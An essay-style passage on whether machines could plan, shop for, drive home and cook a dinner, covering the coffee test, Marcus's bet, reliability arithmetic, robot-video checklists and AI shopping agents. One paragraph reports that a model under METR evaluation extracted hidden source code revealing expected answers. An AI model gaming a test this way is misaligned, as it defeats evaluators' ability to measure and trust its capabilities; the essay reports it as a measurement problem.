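# Could a machine shop for, drive home and cook dinner? General competence and task-specific systems

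## The dinner task and the claim made about it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for a machine whose competence is about as broad as a person's. Researchers have never agreed on a definition, and some have instead proposed an everyday job as a test, arguing that a machine that can do it in an unfamiliar house must have something like general competence. One such job is the dinner task, which consists of choosing a meal, buying its ingredients in a shop, bringing them home by car and cooking them in an ordinary kitchen, without human help. Most adults can do all of it, and few would list it among their skills. People who doubt that machines are close to general competence often cite errands like this. Their opponents respond with arguments about robots and about how much the errand would prove.

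### An ordinary evening

Suppose a couple are staying in a friend's house. At 4 p.m. they ask a machine for dinner for four people at 7:30, and mention that one guest is allergic to sesame. The machine has not been in this kitchen before and does not know the supermarket ten minutes away.

The machine has to settle on a dish that four people will eat, that contains no sesame, and that can be made with the pans in the house in the hours left. To choose one, it has to open cupboards. It finds rice, half a bottle of unlabelled oil, and an oven full of baking trays. The shop has sold out of chicken thighs, the flatbreads have seeds on them, and the ingredients of the ready-made sauce are in very small type on the back of the jar. The machine must choose substitutes, pay, and pack the bags without crushing the tomatoes. Then it has to load the car, drive back in whatever traffic and weather there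 is, park, and carry everything up the steps. In the kitchen it should first wash the chopping board, because the owner made hummus yesterday and hummus contains sesame. It must then work an unfamiliar hob, open a tight lid, judge when the meat is done, and have the rice and vegetables ready at about the same time.

The allergy makes some mistakes much more serious than others. Overcooked rice is a disappointment, but missing one word on a jar in the shop could put a guest in hospital once dinner is served. Much of the difficulty is in the handoffs, where one stage or system ends and the next must start from the state it left. If the shop has no chicken thighs and the machine brings home a whole chicken, the cooking stage has to work with that, and half past seven may no longer be realistic.

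In 2024 Scientific American's *Scientists Are Putting ChatGPT Brains Inside Robot Bodies* described a very similar task. Ishika Singh, a doctoral student at the University of Southern California, wanted to build a robot that could go into a kitchen, look through the fridge and cabinets, make a dish or two from what it found and set the table. It would have to cope with a guest who could eat neither gluten nor dairy, a rice cooker that might be on a high shelf, and butter on the floor. The magazine observed that a child can do this but no robot could. Singh's robot would start with food already in the house, while the dinner task also requires shopping and driving home.

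### Coffee, cooking and a bet

The best-known forerunner is the coffee test. In a 2007 interview, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak doubted that a robot would ever be able to walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Weber (2015) reported in *What Does 'The Woz' Want?* that he later challenged inventors to build a robot that could do it in his own house.

Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, turned the remark into a test with rules. The robot starts outside the door of a typical house or flat. It rings or knocks, explains itself to a householder who has no connection with the team that built it, and goes in when invited. It must find the kitchen, the coffee and the equipment, make the coffee to the householder's taste and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically. They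 thought the lack of a defined problem was a greater difficulty than any single ability the task requires. In most research somebody gives the machine a defined problem, but here it has to discover what the problems are. A builder could load a database of every coffee maker on the market, but could hardly script the movements for every combination of machine, worktop and coffee tin.

They also thought the test very difficult to cheat, because the only reasonably economical way to pass it would be to build a robot that can learn household chores in general. This holds only as long as drilling a robot on making coffee alone, in a great many kitchens, costs more than building one that learns. A company with enough money might try the drilling. Dinner is harder to drill for because it involves more steps.

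The Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* pointed out that coffee-making is a special case of an older and much larger proposal, the employment test of the AI researcher Nils Nilsson. In 2005 Nilsson suggested measuring progress by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines can do acceptably. His sample of jobs ranged from paralegal and computer programmer to dishwasher and housekeeping cleaner. Adams and colleagues named physical shopping among the further scenarios that researchers might develop, because it combines exploring, evaluating and planning. Versions that combine driving, shopping and cooking also appear in informal online discussion of AGI.

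The step from coffee to cooking came with a bet. At the end of May 2022 Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that he expected AGI by 2029. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and a persistent critic of current AI methods, answered with an open letter. Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, offered to bet $100,000 on five things that AI would still be unable to do in 2029:

- watch a film and say accurately what is going on in it;
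- read a novel and reliably answer questions about its plot and characters;
- work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen;
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description;
- turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a symbolic form that allows formal checking.

Musk would win if AI managed at least three of the tasks. In June 2024 Marcus added that a single system would have to manage them, since three separate systems "would obviously not count as general". Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, restated the cooking task as work in "any old random kitchen" and reported that others had raised the pool to half a million dollars. On 7 June 2022 Marcus added a note to the letter saying that Musk had still not replied.

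Only one of the five items, cooking, needs a body. Musk's side could therefore have won the bet on films, novels and code without meeting the cooking criterion. Marcus did not say how many dishes a competent cook should be able to make, or how often they should come out right; he left the ground rules to be agreed later. He said that a general-purpose domestic robot would need far more intelligence than a self-driving car, because roads follow much the same pattern from town to town, while every home is different and has its own dangers.

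### Why easy things can be hard

Marcus ordered his five items from what most people find easiest to what takes the most expertise, so cooking ranks below programming and formal mathematics. The order may well be different for machines. Moravec's paradox is the observation that what people find easy can be hard for machines, and vice versa. The roboticist Hans Moravec noted in the 1980s that computers could perform at an adult level at draughts or on intelligence tests but lacked the perception and movement of a one-year-old. He argued that natural selection has refined seeing, balancing and grasping for so long that people do them without effort and cannot say how, whereas abstract reasoning evolved recently and feels difficult because people are not especially good at it.

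Language models have sharpened the contrast. Stefanie Tellex, a roboticist at Brown University, told Scientific American, half joking, that "the language understanding is amazing, and the robots suck". A model trained on thousands of recipes can explain how to fillet a salmon, but a robot with a two-fingered gripper cannot do it delicately. Small physical changes also matter, since moving a curtain can change the light on an object and make it harder for the robot's camera to pick out. The paradox describes where machines have been weak, but it gives no reason why they must stay weak there.

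### Task-specific and generalist systems

A task-specific system is one that people must redesign or retrain before it can do a different kind of task. A generalist system can do many kinds of task and take on new ones with little or no retraining. A person, by comparison, can work as a cook this year and a driver the next, and look after children at the weekend. She needs some instruction for each new job, perhaps only a morning of watching somebody else. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could not apply its skill to any other field without substantial reprogramming. Adams and colleagues made a similar point about Watson, IBM's quiz-playing system, and compared moving it into insurance to performing brain surgery on an employee whenever a new sort of task comes up.

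Robots have mostly been task-specific in the strictest sense, with an engineer writing the program for the task in advance. That works in factories and in restaurants where robots make burgers or dosas by repeating exactly the same steps. The newer approach replaces the written instructions with a policy, a learned program that turns what a robot senses into its next movements. A policy commonly learns from demonstrations, which are recordings of a person steering the robot through a task, often by teleoperation, or control from a distance. A person can also do the whole job by teleoperation, so a film of a robot making an omelette is little evidence that it can cook by itself until the viewer knows whether anybody was steering. A policy can be task-specific or generalist. One that has learned only from demonstrations of shirt-folding will probably be no use for cooking.

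Generality comes in degrees, and one measure of it is breadth. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes five levels. An agent at the lowest level masters a single game but cannot transfer its ability even to closely related domains, while one at the highest covers the entire range of human cognitive tasks. Because the scale covers only cognitive tasks, an agent could rank near the top without being able to lift a saucepan. The test in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* is deliberately limited in the same way, covering only what a remote worker could do at a computer.

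The number of tasks a system can do can be misleading by itself as a measure of general competence. Gato, a model from the AI company DeepMind, could play many games, label images, hold a conversation and operate a robot, as O'Reilly's *Closer to AGI?* described, but such a list doesn't show how a system would handle a task that isn't on it. It also matters whether adding a task takes a sentence of instruction, an afternoon of demonstrations or a new engineering project. Bergmann and Downie (2024), in *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, an explainer for IBM, see this as the weak point of current models that handle both text and images. In their view, such models do more and more kinds of work but are limited to a finite set of skills found in their training data, and cannot go on to learn, say, driving.

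Another aspect of generality is handling the unexpected, meaning a change within a task rather than a new task. The sold-out chicken is a mild example. According to *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), even a small change of context typically requires people to do some reprogramming or reconfiguration of a narrow system. Marcus explained in his letter that everyday situations supply plenty of training data, while rare ones supply very little. People handle the rare ones by reasoning from incomplete information, which he thought the popular methods of 2022 did badly. A robot can have some aspects of generality without others. For example, it might know forty recipes and learn another from a single demonstration, but still be unable to continue when a drawer sticks.

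### The claim in three parts

The sceptical argument that people build on errands like the dinner task runs together three statements, which need different evidence:

1. The dinner task is far from solved.
2. Building a separate model for each task cannot reach the breadth of what people do.
3. Therefore general autonomy, a machine acting without help over an open range of everyday tasks, is far off.

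The disagreement is mostly about how far machines are from being able to make dinner. Brumfiel (2025), in *ChatGPT can help write an essay*, began from the fact that AI can find a recipe but cannot cook the dinner. Yet the researcher he was reporting on, Chelsea Finn of Stanford University, believes that AI may be on the cusp of a new era in robotics. By contrast, according to SciTechDaily's *Why AI May Never Reach Human Intelligence*, the computer scientist Peter Denning argues that people's practical skills in thousands of domains cannot pass to machines at all, because nobody knows how to encode know-how. His evidence includes Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge, which collected 25 million entries over 40 years and, he says, still fell short of a background of common sense. Demonstrations are an attempt to get round this obstacle, since a recording of a person's movements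 passes on some know-how without anybody putting it into words. Experiments can measure how much know-how is passed on this way.

Another objection is that kitchens are the wrong place to test a machine. People who want to automate a chore usually change the equipment, which is why homes have dishwashers and not robots standing at the sink. Kitchens are designed for human hands and human height, so a machine may fail there more because of its gripper than its intelligence. This is a fair objection to judging a machine's intelligence by whether it can make dinner, but a weaker one to a claim about autonomy in the homes people have now.

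Some opponents of the statement about separate models think that no single general system is necessary. *Book Review* (2019), an essay on Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence*, presents the view that a collection of specialised AI services would be enough, and that there is no reason to write one program that both translates and plays Go. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has similarly observed that a self-driving car does not need general intelligence, though a general intelligence ought to be able to drive. Other opponents would add an orchestrator, a general model that plans a task and calls other systems or tools to carry out its parts. Bergmann and Downie describe this pattern as typical of the integrative approach, which they take to be the focus of most current work towards AGI, and Communications of the ACM's *Can LLMs Make Robots Smarter* discusses how robots could draw on specialised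 kitchen models. The psychologist Alison Gopnik goes further in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, denying that general intelligence exists in machines or in people, because different problems need different abilities.

The claim that general autonomy is far off does not follow from the other two statements alone. Somebody could accept that the dinner task is far from solved today, and that separate models will never add up to human breadth, and still expect general autonomy fairly soon, because one generalist system might learn all the tasks. The "therefore" needs a further premise, that generalist systems are also a long way off. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, supplies one by listing basic research problems, including generalisation and reliability, on which its author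 sees no progress from language models. Musk, who gave a date of 2029, evidently rejected any such premise. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, two AI researchers whom Bergmann and Downie cite, have argued that advanced language models are already AGI. They are referring to the range of topics and tasks that such a model can handle, and one can agree with them about that and still lack a machine that can cook the dinner.

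## Setting the test and measuring reliability

A robot that makes dinner once in a kitchen its builders arranged has done something impressive, but a family who wanted dinner from it every evening would also need to know how often it works in houses like theirs and whether anyone was standing by to help. People who watch the same robot can disagree about whether it passed simply because they never decided what would count as passing.

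### Rules for a judge

The evening described earlier, with four people, a 7:30 deadline and a sesame allergy, can be the model for a test. The numbers in the table are illustrative, and the two sides of a bet could negotiate any of them.

| Part of the test | Rule |
|---|---|
| Start | It is 4 p.m. in a house that neither the machine nor its builders have seen, near a shop that is equally new to them. Nobody has tidied up or laid out tools. The machine has a car, a payment card and a request that states the number of people, the hour and any allergies. |
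| Right food | The meal fits the request and contains nothing that a guest must avoid. |
| Edible | Guests who do not know who cooked it would eat a normal portion. |
| Safe | Meat reaches a safe temperature, no allergen gets onto the plate from a board or knife, and nobody comes to harm in the house, in the shop or on the road. |
| On time | Everyone has food within 15 minutes of the agreed hour. |
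| Kitchen in order | The hob is off, leftovers are in the fridge, the pans are clean and nothing is broken. |
| Cost | The shopping costs at most one and a half times what a local adult spends on the same request. |
| Help | The household may answer questions about what it wants, and shop staff may do what they do for any customer. Any other help counts as an intervention. |
| Variety | The machine makes 300 dinners in 100 kitchens, with food from at least 30 shops. |

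Most of these rules close a loophole. A team that knew the house in advance could spend a month mapping its kitchen, and a machine with no spending limit could buy three of each ingredient in case it dropped some.

The time limit could also be based on how long people take, as it is in BEHAVIOR, a yearly competition in which robot policies do household chores in a simulator. According to *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026), an attempt may last 1.5 times as long as the average human demonstration of the task, down from 2 times under the 2025 rules. For the dinner task, a judge could time some ordinary adults doing it in the same kitchens and shops. Their results would also suggest a fair pass mark, since a few of them would presumably make mistakes, such as forgetting the rice or missing the word "tahini" on a label.

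The judge should also record how much time and computation the machine uses. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes another team's agent that needed on average more than 400 minutes and 70 million tokens (the units of text a language model processes) for each simulated task, including preparation. That is longer than the three and a half hours the couple in the borrowed house have.

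### What counts as passing

Suppose the dinner has ten goal conditions and the machine meets all of them except the one about sesame. It scores 0.9 with partial credit and 0 without. BEHAVIOR reports both kinds of score. The Q-score is the average fraction of goal conditions met per attempt, and the full-task success rate is the share of attempts that met every condition. The two can be far apart. He and colleagues' own system, for example, had a Q-score of 0.615 and a full-task success rate of 41.2%.

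Partial credit is useful to robot developers because it reveals small improvements sooner. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) found that scoring graded progress distinguished competing policies faster than scoring pass or fail. Its test procedure, which lets an evaluator stop early, needed up to 70% fewer trials than standard methods. But a claim that a machine can make dinner should rest on full success, because somebody has to deal with whatever the machine left undone and may not know that it was left undone.

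If a person frees a stuck drawer, the attempt fails even if dinner gets made, because the task excludes human help. The judge should still record when the person stepped in and whether the machine or a person detected the problem, because a machine that fails one evening in twenty and calls for help each time is much easier to live with than one that fails equally often and carries on. Remote help needs the closest monitoring because nobody in the kitchen can see it.

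The rules don't specify how many systems may take part. Marcus wanted a single system for his bet, but it makes no difference to the household whether one program drives and another cooks. A test of autonomy can allow any combination if the team declares it beforehand and leaves it unchanged for all 300 dinners. Larchenko and colleagues trained one policy for all 100 BEHAVIOR tasks, but on 14 of them they handed control to an agent built on the language model GPT-6 Astra, which had done better in their trials. They disclose this, but someone who heard only about the single policy would credit it with the agent's successes. Their agent also began every attempt from a frozen copy of an earlier practice session. The dinner rules would permit such practice in other houses but not in the test houses.

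It also matters how the machine got its result. A machine could meet nearly every condition in the table by ordering a takeaway and putting it on plates. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, met this problem in software when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). The measurement depended heavily on how the evaluators treated cheating. In one task, for instance, the model had extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

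Scoring software can also record false successes. *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price* (2026) excluded five of 200 simulated test scenes because the software recorded a success after about 0.3 seconds, before the robot had done anything meaningful. With those scenes included, a policy that did nothing would have scored 2.5%. The remedy was to watch the recording of every claimed success, and anyone judging the dinner test should do the same.

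### Sixty steps

Suppose dinner takes 60 steps: 5 to choose the meal, 20 in the shop, 10 to get everything home and 25 in the kitchen. A step might be taking the right jar off a shelf or draining the rice. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and all n steps must succeed, the chance of complete success is pⁿ.

If each step succeeds independently 99% of the time, the machine has a 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%, chance of completing all 60 steps. At 99.9% per step, the chance rises to about 94%. To reach 95% overall, the machine needs a success rate of about 99.91% per step, or one failure in roughly 1,170 steps.

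A 99% success rate per step means little unless we know how much of the job each step covers. If we divide the evening into 60 steps, a robot with that success rate would still spoil almost half its dinners. Someone else might divide the same evening into 120 smaller steps, each of which should fail about half as often.

This is too harsh on any machine that can correct itself. People drop spoons and take the wrong jar all the time, and dinner survives because they notice. Let d be the share of failures that the machine notices, and give it one retry with the same chance of success as the first attempt. The chance of getting through a step becomes:

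p + (1 − p) × d × p

A machine that fails at 5% of its steps would complete a 60-step dinner about 5% of the time (0.95⁶⁰) if it could not recover from failures. If it detected 90% of its failures and retried each of those steps once, its chance of success per step would rise to 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.99275, and its chance of completing the dinner to about 65%.

Detecting more failures helps more than allowing more retries. With unlimited retries, the same machine would succeed only about 73% of the time, because it would still miss one failure in ten. With a single retry but 99% of failures detected, it would succeed about 84% of the time. A builder who has to choose may therefore gain more from a better way of checking whether the rice went into the pan than from an arm that can retry more often.

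### When steps are not independent

The 65% assumes that a retry is independent of the first attempt, which often isn't true. A lid that was too tight for the gripper the first time will still be too tight the second. If retries worked only half the time, 65% would fall to about 19%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on software tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying could help only with the tasks that had mixed results.

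Shared causes of failure can also make the plain formula wrong, sometimes by making it too pessimistic. Suppose a machine works perfectly on nine evenings in ten, but on the tenth a smear on its camera lowers the success rate of every step to 90%. Its average success rate per step is 99%, from which the formula predicts that it will complete 55% of its dinners. It actually completes about 90%, because the failures fall on the same evenings. This is better for the household, but a tester who sees only a week of good evenings will find nothing wrong.

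Each step also depends on how earlier steps left things. He and colleagues point out that small control errors can accumulate over a household task, and they cite experiments in which completing one skill did not necessarily leave things as the next skill required. A robot might complete the step of putting a pan on the hob but leave the handle where its arm can't reach it. The handoffs between shop, car and kitchen create more chances for this kind of failure.

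Some errors can't be fixed by trying again. Burnt garlic can't be restored, and the shop may have closed by half past six. If five of the 60 steps allow no retry, the clumsy machine's success rate drops from 65% to about 52%.

Worse, an irreversible error may hurt somebody. Suppose one machine drops a spoon on ten evenings a year, while another makes only one error, serving sesame to a guest who is allergic to it. The second machine has the lower failure rate, but no sensible household would prefer it. The judge should count serious harm, such as a crash on the way home or a case of food poisoning, separately from minor errors and set a far stricter limit on it, because no number of good dinners makes up for it. Some research tools have begun to make this possible in simulation. Software from the RobIn Lab at the University of Texas adds a running "health" display to simulated chores such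 as turning on a stove, so that an evaluator can see damage as well as completion.

### How many dinners a claim needs

If a machine's true failure rate is q, the chance that it makes n dinners in a row without failing is (1 − q)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when q is about 3/n. So a judge who sees n dinners without a failure can say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To support a claim of 99% reliability, the machine needs about 300 dinners without a failure, which is why the rules use that number. If it fails once, the requirement rises to about 475 dinners.

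The next table uses the same 60 steps without recovery and assumes that the household wants dinner every night of the year.

| Full-task success rate | Success needed per step | Failed dinners a year | Flawless dinners needed to support the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98.9% | about 180 | 5 |
| 80% | 99.63% | 73 | 14 |
| 95% | 99.91% | 18 | 59 |
| 99% | 99.983% | about 4 | 299 |
| 99.9% | 99.998% | about 1 in three years | 2,995 |

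A 95% success rate would be remarkable for a robot today, but the family would need to find another dinner about once every three weeks. Many people might accept 99% if the roughly four failures a year were cold or late dinners.

Robot researchers usually run far fewer trials. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), from Cornell University and the Toyota Research Institute, complained that papers commonly report a success rate with little or no information about the number of runs, the starting conditions or what counted as success. Small numbers prove surprisingly little even when everything goes well. According to *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true rate of 72%. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, gives a lower bound of 83.2% for 20 out of 20. (Both use two-sided intervals, which are a little more cautious than the 3/n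 rule.)

*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) estimates that measuring one policy's success rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 real runs. Comparing two policies takes more. *Physical AI* calculates that telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one requires about 356 independent trials of each policy, at the usual statistical standards. With only 20 runs of each, according to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, an 18-point lead still leaves more than a one-in-ten chance that the policy with the lower score is the better one.

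Real trials are slow and expensive, so researchers look for ways to run fewer. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) proposes combining a small number of real trials with many simulated ones. The number of real trials this avoids depends on how well the simulator predicts real results. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* reports that one such method avoids up to a quarter of them when simulated and real results agree closely, and none when they are unrelated. Simulated kitchens could shorten a dinner test somewhat, but I don't expect them to replace it.

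All these counts assume that trials are independent, and *Physical AI* warns that robot trials may not be if they share a setup or an operator. Three hundred dinners in one kitchen are good evidence of how the machine performs there but weak evidence about other kitchens, so the rules require 100 kitchens. By the 3/n rule, success in all 100 would suggest that the machine would fail in at most about 3% of similar kitchens. Success in all 30 shops would give a limit of about 10%, so a sceptic could reasonably ask for more shops.

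A test of this size cannot measure the risk of serious harm. To show that a machine seriously injures somebody less than once in 100,000 dinners, a judge would need about 300,000 dinners without a serious injury. That evidence can only come from many machines in service, together with safeguards engineers can check directly, such as a hob that switches itself off.

### Raising the bar from 50% to 80%

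Software tasks show how much the required success rate matters. METR times skilled people on software tasks, has AI agents attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the time a task takes a person. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50%, and its 80% time horizon is the length at which that chance is 80%. Both horizons are measured in the time a person needs for the task, not the time the agent spends working.

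In March 2026 METR evaluated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reported a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* (2026), relaying findings from the Forecasting Research Institute, put the 80% horizon at only 3 hours 6 minutes. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% therefore reduces the software work the model can handle from two working days' worth to a single morning's.

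Even 80% reliability would mean 73 failed dinners a year. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. A curve of the same general shape through the two Mythos figures would put the 99% horizon at roughly four minutes. That is a crude extrapolation, far outside what METR has measured. METR also considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

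Requiring higher reliability may delay success without preventing it. METR has found very similar trends at 50% and 80% reliability, and expects the same at stricter levels. Mythos's 50% and 80% horizons are about 2.4 doublings apart. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time in METR's original plot as four months, so at that pace the 80% horizon would trail the 50% horizon by nine or ten months.

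The technology writer Ramez Naam disputes how far such trends apply outside benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he uses OpenAI's internal data to argue that the 80%-success time horizon on real work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart had predicted.

A time horizon measured on software tasks cannot be applied to kitchen work. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them. METR found that agents do substantially worse when someone assesses their work as a whole, which is how guests assess a dinner.

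### Reading a robot video

Most people will see a video of the machine rather than watch it make 300 dinners, or even one. Ars Technica's *The skeptic's guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* (2026) describes a significant gap between such demonstrations and proof that the same robots can do the job reliably and repeatedly.

One of the main reasons for the gap is that a person may be steering the robot, and viewers are poor at spotting this. In *Robot Demonstration Videos Should Include Transparency Disclosures*, Nakajima (2026) showed robot videos to 9,341 people in six countries. Without labels, they judged correctly whether a person was steering the robot 52.4% of the time, hardly better than chance. They were wrong more often about autonomous robots than about steered ones, so they were not simply gullible. Labels raised the overall figure by only 2.9 percentage points.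 Nakajima worked for the Robotics & AI Institute and used its videos so that she could be sure which robots were autonomous. Other companies' videos might give different results.

A viewer can do better by looking for particular things. Rosen, Tellex and Konidaris (2020), in *Steps Towards Best Practices For Robot Videos*, wrote a checklist for people who make such films, and most of it works equally well for people who watch them:

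- Playback speed. Look for a label such as "2x". At ten times normal speed, a three-minute film of a robot chopping onions represents half an hour of chopping.
- Cuts. An unbroken shot is much better evidence than a series of close-ups, which may come from different attempts. Rosen and colleagues use a film from Tellex's own collaborators as a bad example. In it a robot makes cookies, but the viewer cannot tell how much stirring the editor removed or whether the shots show a single batch.
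- Number of attempts. A machine that succeeds one time in ten has a 90% chance of producing at least one good take in 22 tries. Even if the film shows the only attempt anybody made, one success rules out, with 95% confidence, only success rates below 5%.
- Prepared kitchen. Check whether the ingredients are already washed and laid out, whether the cupboards are open, and whether markers or extra cameras in the room help the robot find things. The film should also make clear whether the robot has practised in that kitchen.
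- Teleoperation. Look for a plain statement that nobody was steering the robot or choosing its next action, whether in the room or from a distance. Ackerman, in *Tips for Making a Good Robot Video*, wants any assistance identified in the film itself, since a caption is easily lost when people share the clip.

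## Choosing and buying the food

The couple in the borrowed house gave the machine a number of people, an hour and an allergy but no dish, so it has to decide what to cook before it buys anything. Language models make this part fairly easy. Clementine, an assistant that the American grocery-delivery company Instacart launched in 2026, turns requests as loose as "high-protein easy dinners for two" into a basket from a chosen shop, according to Modern Retail's *Instacart launches custom AI assistants for retailers, and its own*. The test rules also allow the machine to ask questions when it is unsure, such as whether the guests like spicy food.

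It is harder to know what is already in the cupboards. Instacart's assistants draw on 1.6 billion past orders and on stock data from about 100,000 stores, but an order history shows what somebody bought, not what is left. In a friend's house, the order history is for a different kitchen. The couple could photograph the shelves, but the judge would have to record that as an intervention because they would be doing part of the job. Software that bought every ingredient to be safe would buy rice that was already there and might exceed the spending limit.

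Even a robot that opens the cupboards can't identify everything by looking. The half bottle of unlabelled oil might be sesame oil, so a careful machine would leave it alone and add a small bottle of sunflower oil to the shopping list.

### Ordering through a software agent

A software agent can use an online shop in two ways. It can use the website as a customer does, clicking and typing, after reading an image of the screen or the text behind it. This works in principle with any shop, though a pop-up or a new page layout can cause errors. It can also use an interface that the shop provides for programs, sending a search for "chicken thighs" and getting back product numbers, prices and stock levels. *ShoppingBench* (2025) gave agents six tools of this second kind in a simulated shop with more than 2.5 million real products from the retailer Lazada. In either case, the language model uses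 each result to choose the next search or click until the basket is full.

Then the agent has to pay. The Polish article *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy* reported that OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet for a limited group of American subscribers on 13 November 2026. The user enters a card once. Before each purchase she checks the products, the amount and the card, and confirms with her face or a fingerprint. Neither the agent nor the shop sees the real card number, because the payment uses a substitute number called a token. In October Walmart announced a looser option, in which a customer may let an agent spend up to a set limit, for example $50, without asking each time. A limit makes a large unauthorised purchase harder but does little to prevent a small, dangerous one, such as a jar of tahini for someone allergic to sesame.

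Shops can also refuse to deal with an agent at all. The same article reported that Amazon had blocked Muse, an agent from Meta.

Customers have been slow to let machines buy for them. OpenAI's earlier attempt, Instant Checkout, began in September 2025 and soon covered nearly everything on Walmart's website except fresh food, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google chatbot can now shop for you at Walmart and Wayfair* (2026). It therefore couldn't have bought the chicken or the tomatoes. By March 2026, OpenAI was letting shops run their own checkouts instead. In Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT's Instant Checkout*, a Walmart executive said conversion rates inside the chat were a third of those for products that required clicking through to the shop. He said customers feared that buying items one by one would bring them five separate boxes. This is evidence about what people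 will trust an agent to do, but it doesn't show how well the agent shops.

A shopping agent may also serve the retailer's interests over the shopper's. Walmart credits its own agent, Sparky, with a 40% increase in basket size (Best, 2026, *AI shopping agent drives 40% larger baskets, Walmart reveals*). People with a lot to buy may be more likely to use Sparky, so it may not have caused the whole increase. Still, retailers have a reason to want larger baskets that a family on a budget does not share. In December 2026, Instacart began testing advertisements inside its assistant, Clementine, according to PYMNTS's *Instacart Tests Ads in AI Shopping Assistant Clementine* (2026).

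*ComboShoppingBench* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 language models, acting as agents, filled a basket correctly in a simulated online shop and takeaway service. Each of the 291 tasks called for a set of items that belong together, such as the dishes and drinks for a group meal, within a budget and with the best use of five or six coupons, some of which were decoys. The researchers, who work for the Chinese retailer JD.com, built every task around a basket known to be possible, but accepted any other basket that met the requirements.

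The best agent, GPT-5.5 with extended reasoning switched on, succeeded on 61.2% of the tasks. Its separate scores look much healthier:

| What the agent had to get right | GPT-5.5 with reasoning |
|---|---|
| Every requirement in the request | 83.8% |
| Budget and coupon rules together | 83.8% |
| Clear explanation of the order | 92.4% |
| Complete and correct prices and totals | 90.4% |
| All four at once | 61.2% |

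With reasoning switched off, the same model managed only 14.4%, largely because it found the best combination of coupons in just 39.2% of tasks.

A household that needs dinner could accept a missed coupon. If only the requirements and the budget counted, GPT-5.5 would have passed between 70% and 84% of the tasks, depending on how often it failed both on the same task. Even at 84%, it would have got about one order in six wrong. Newer models may well do better, but GPT-5.5 also wrote the tasks, which might have given it an advantage.

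For a dinner with an allergic guest, the kind of error matters more than the number of errors. This scoring would count a wrong pack size, a poor substitute and a missed allergen each as one unmet requirement. The agents also spent no real money, so the test could not expose unauthorised purchases. In about one task in ten, GPT-5.5 left out or misstated some of the prices or discounts. Such errors are a problem for a system like ChatGPT Wallet, which relies on a person to check the order before approving it. If that person has to notice the sesame seeds on the flatbreads, the machine has not done the shopping unaided.

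### Replacing the cream

Suppose the machine has chosen to make chicken in a mushroom and cream sauce, and at five o'clock the couple mention that a second guest cannot eat dairy. The machine can no longer use cream, even though the shop has plenty.

The machine first needs to know what "cannot eat dairy" means. Somebody with lactose intolerance can usually eat lactose-free cream, but the cream still contains milk protein, which is dangerous for somebody with a milk allergy. The machine can ask, and if nobody answers, it should assume an allergy.

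Next it needs to know what the cream does in this dish. Here it adds fat, thickens the sauce and softens the taste of the mushrooms, and it has to survive simmering. In a dessert it might have to hold air when whipped, and a different replacement would be right. Several products could work in the sauce:

| Replacement | In this sauce | For these diners |
|---|---|---|
| Lactose-free cream | Behaves like ordinary cream | Unsafe with a milk allergy |
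| Coconut cream | Thick, but tastes of coconut | Safe for both guests if the label is clear |
| Oat cream | Mild but thin, so it needs longer simmering or some flour | Safe for both guests if the label is clear |
| Cashews blended with water | Rich and mild | Needs a blender, and the machine must ask about nuts |
| Tahini thinned with water | Creamy, with a strong taste | Contains sesame |

The last row is easy to get wrong. Tahini is a standard way to make a sauce creamy without dairy, so an agent that considers only the new guest might choose it and harm the first guest. The agent has to check every substitution against all the earlier requirements.

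The machine would probably choose oat cream because it fits the budget, tastes neutral and doesn't need a blender, which the friend's kitchen may not have. It would also have to leave out the butter that the recipe uses to fry the mushrooms, and tell whatever does the cooking to simmer the sauce for longer. Or it could make the sauce from stock and mustard instead of cream.

A current language model could produce most of this reasoning if somebody asked it the right question. Shops' substitution tools address a narrower problem. Honeywell's Smart Shopping Platform, for example, finds relevant substitutes when a product is unavailable, according to Asianet Newsable's *Google Turns AI Into A Checkout Button For Big Retail*. The most similar product to a missing carton of cream is another brand of cream.

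### A robot among the shelves

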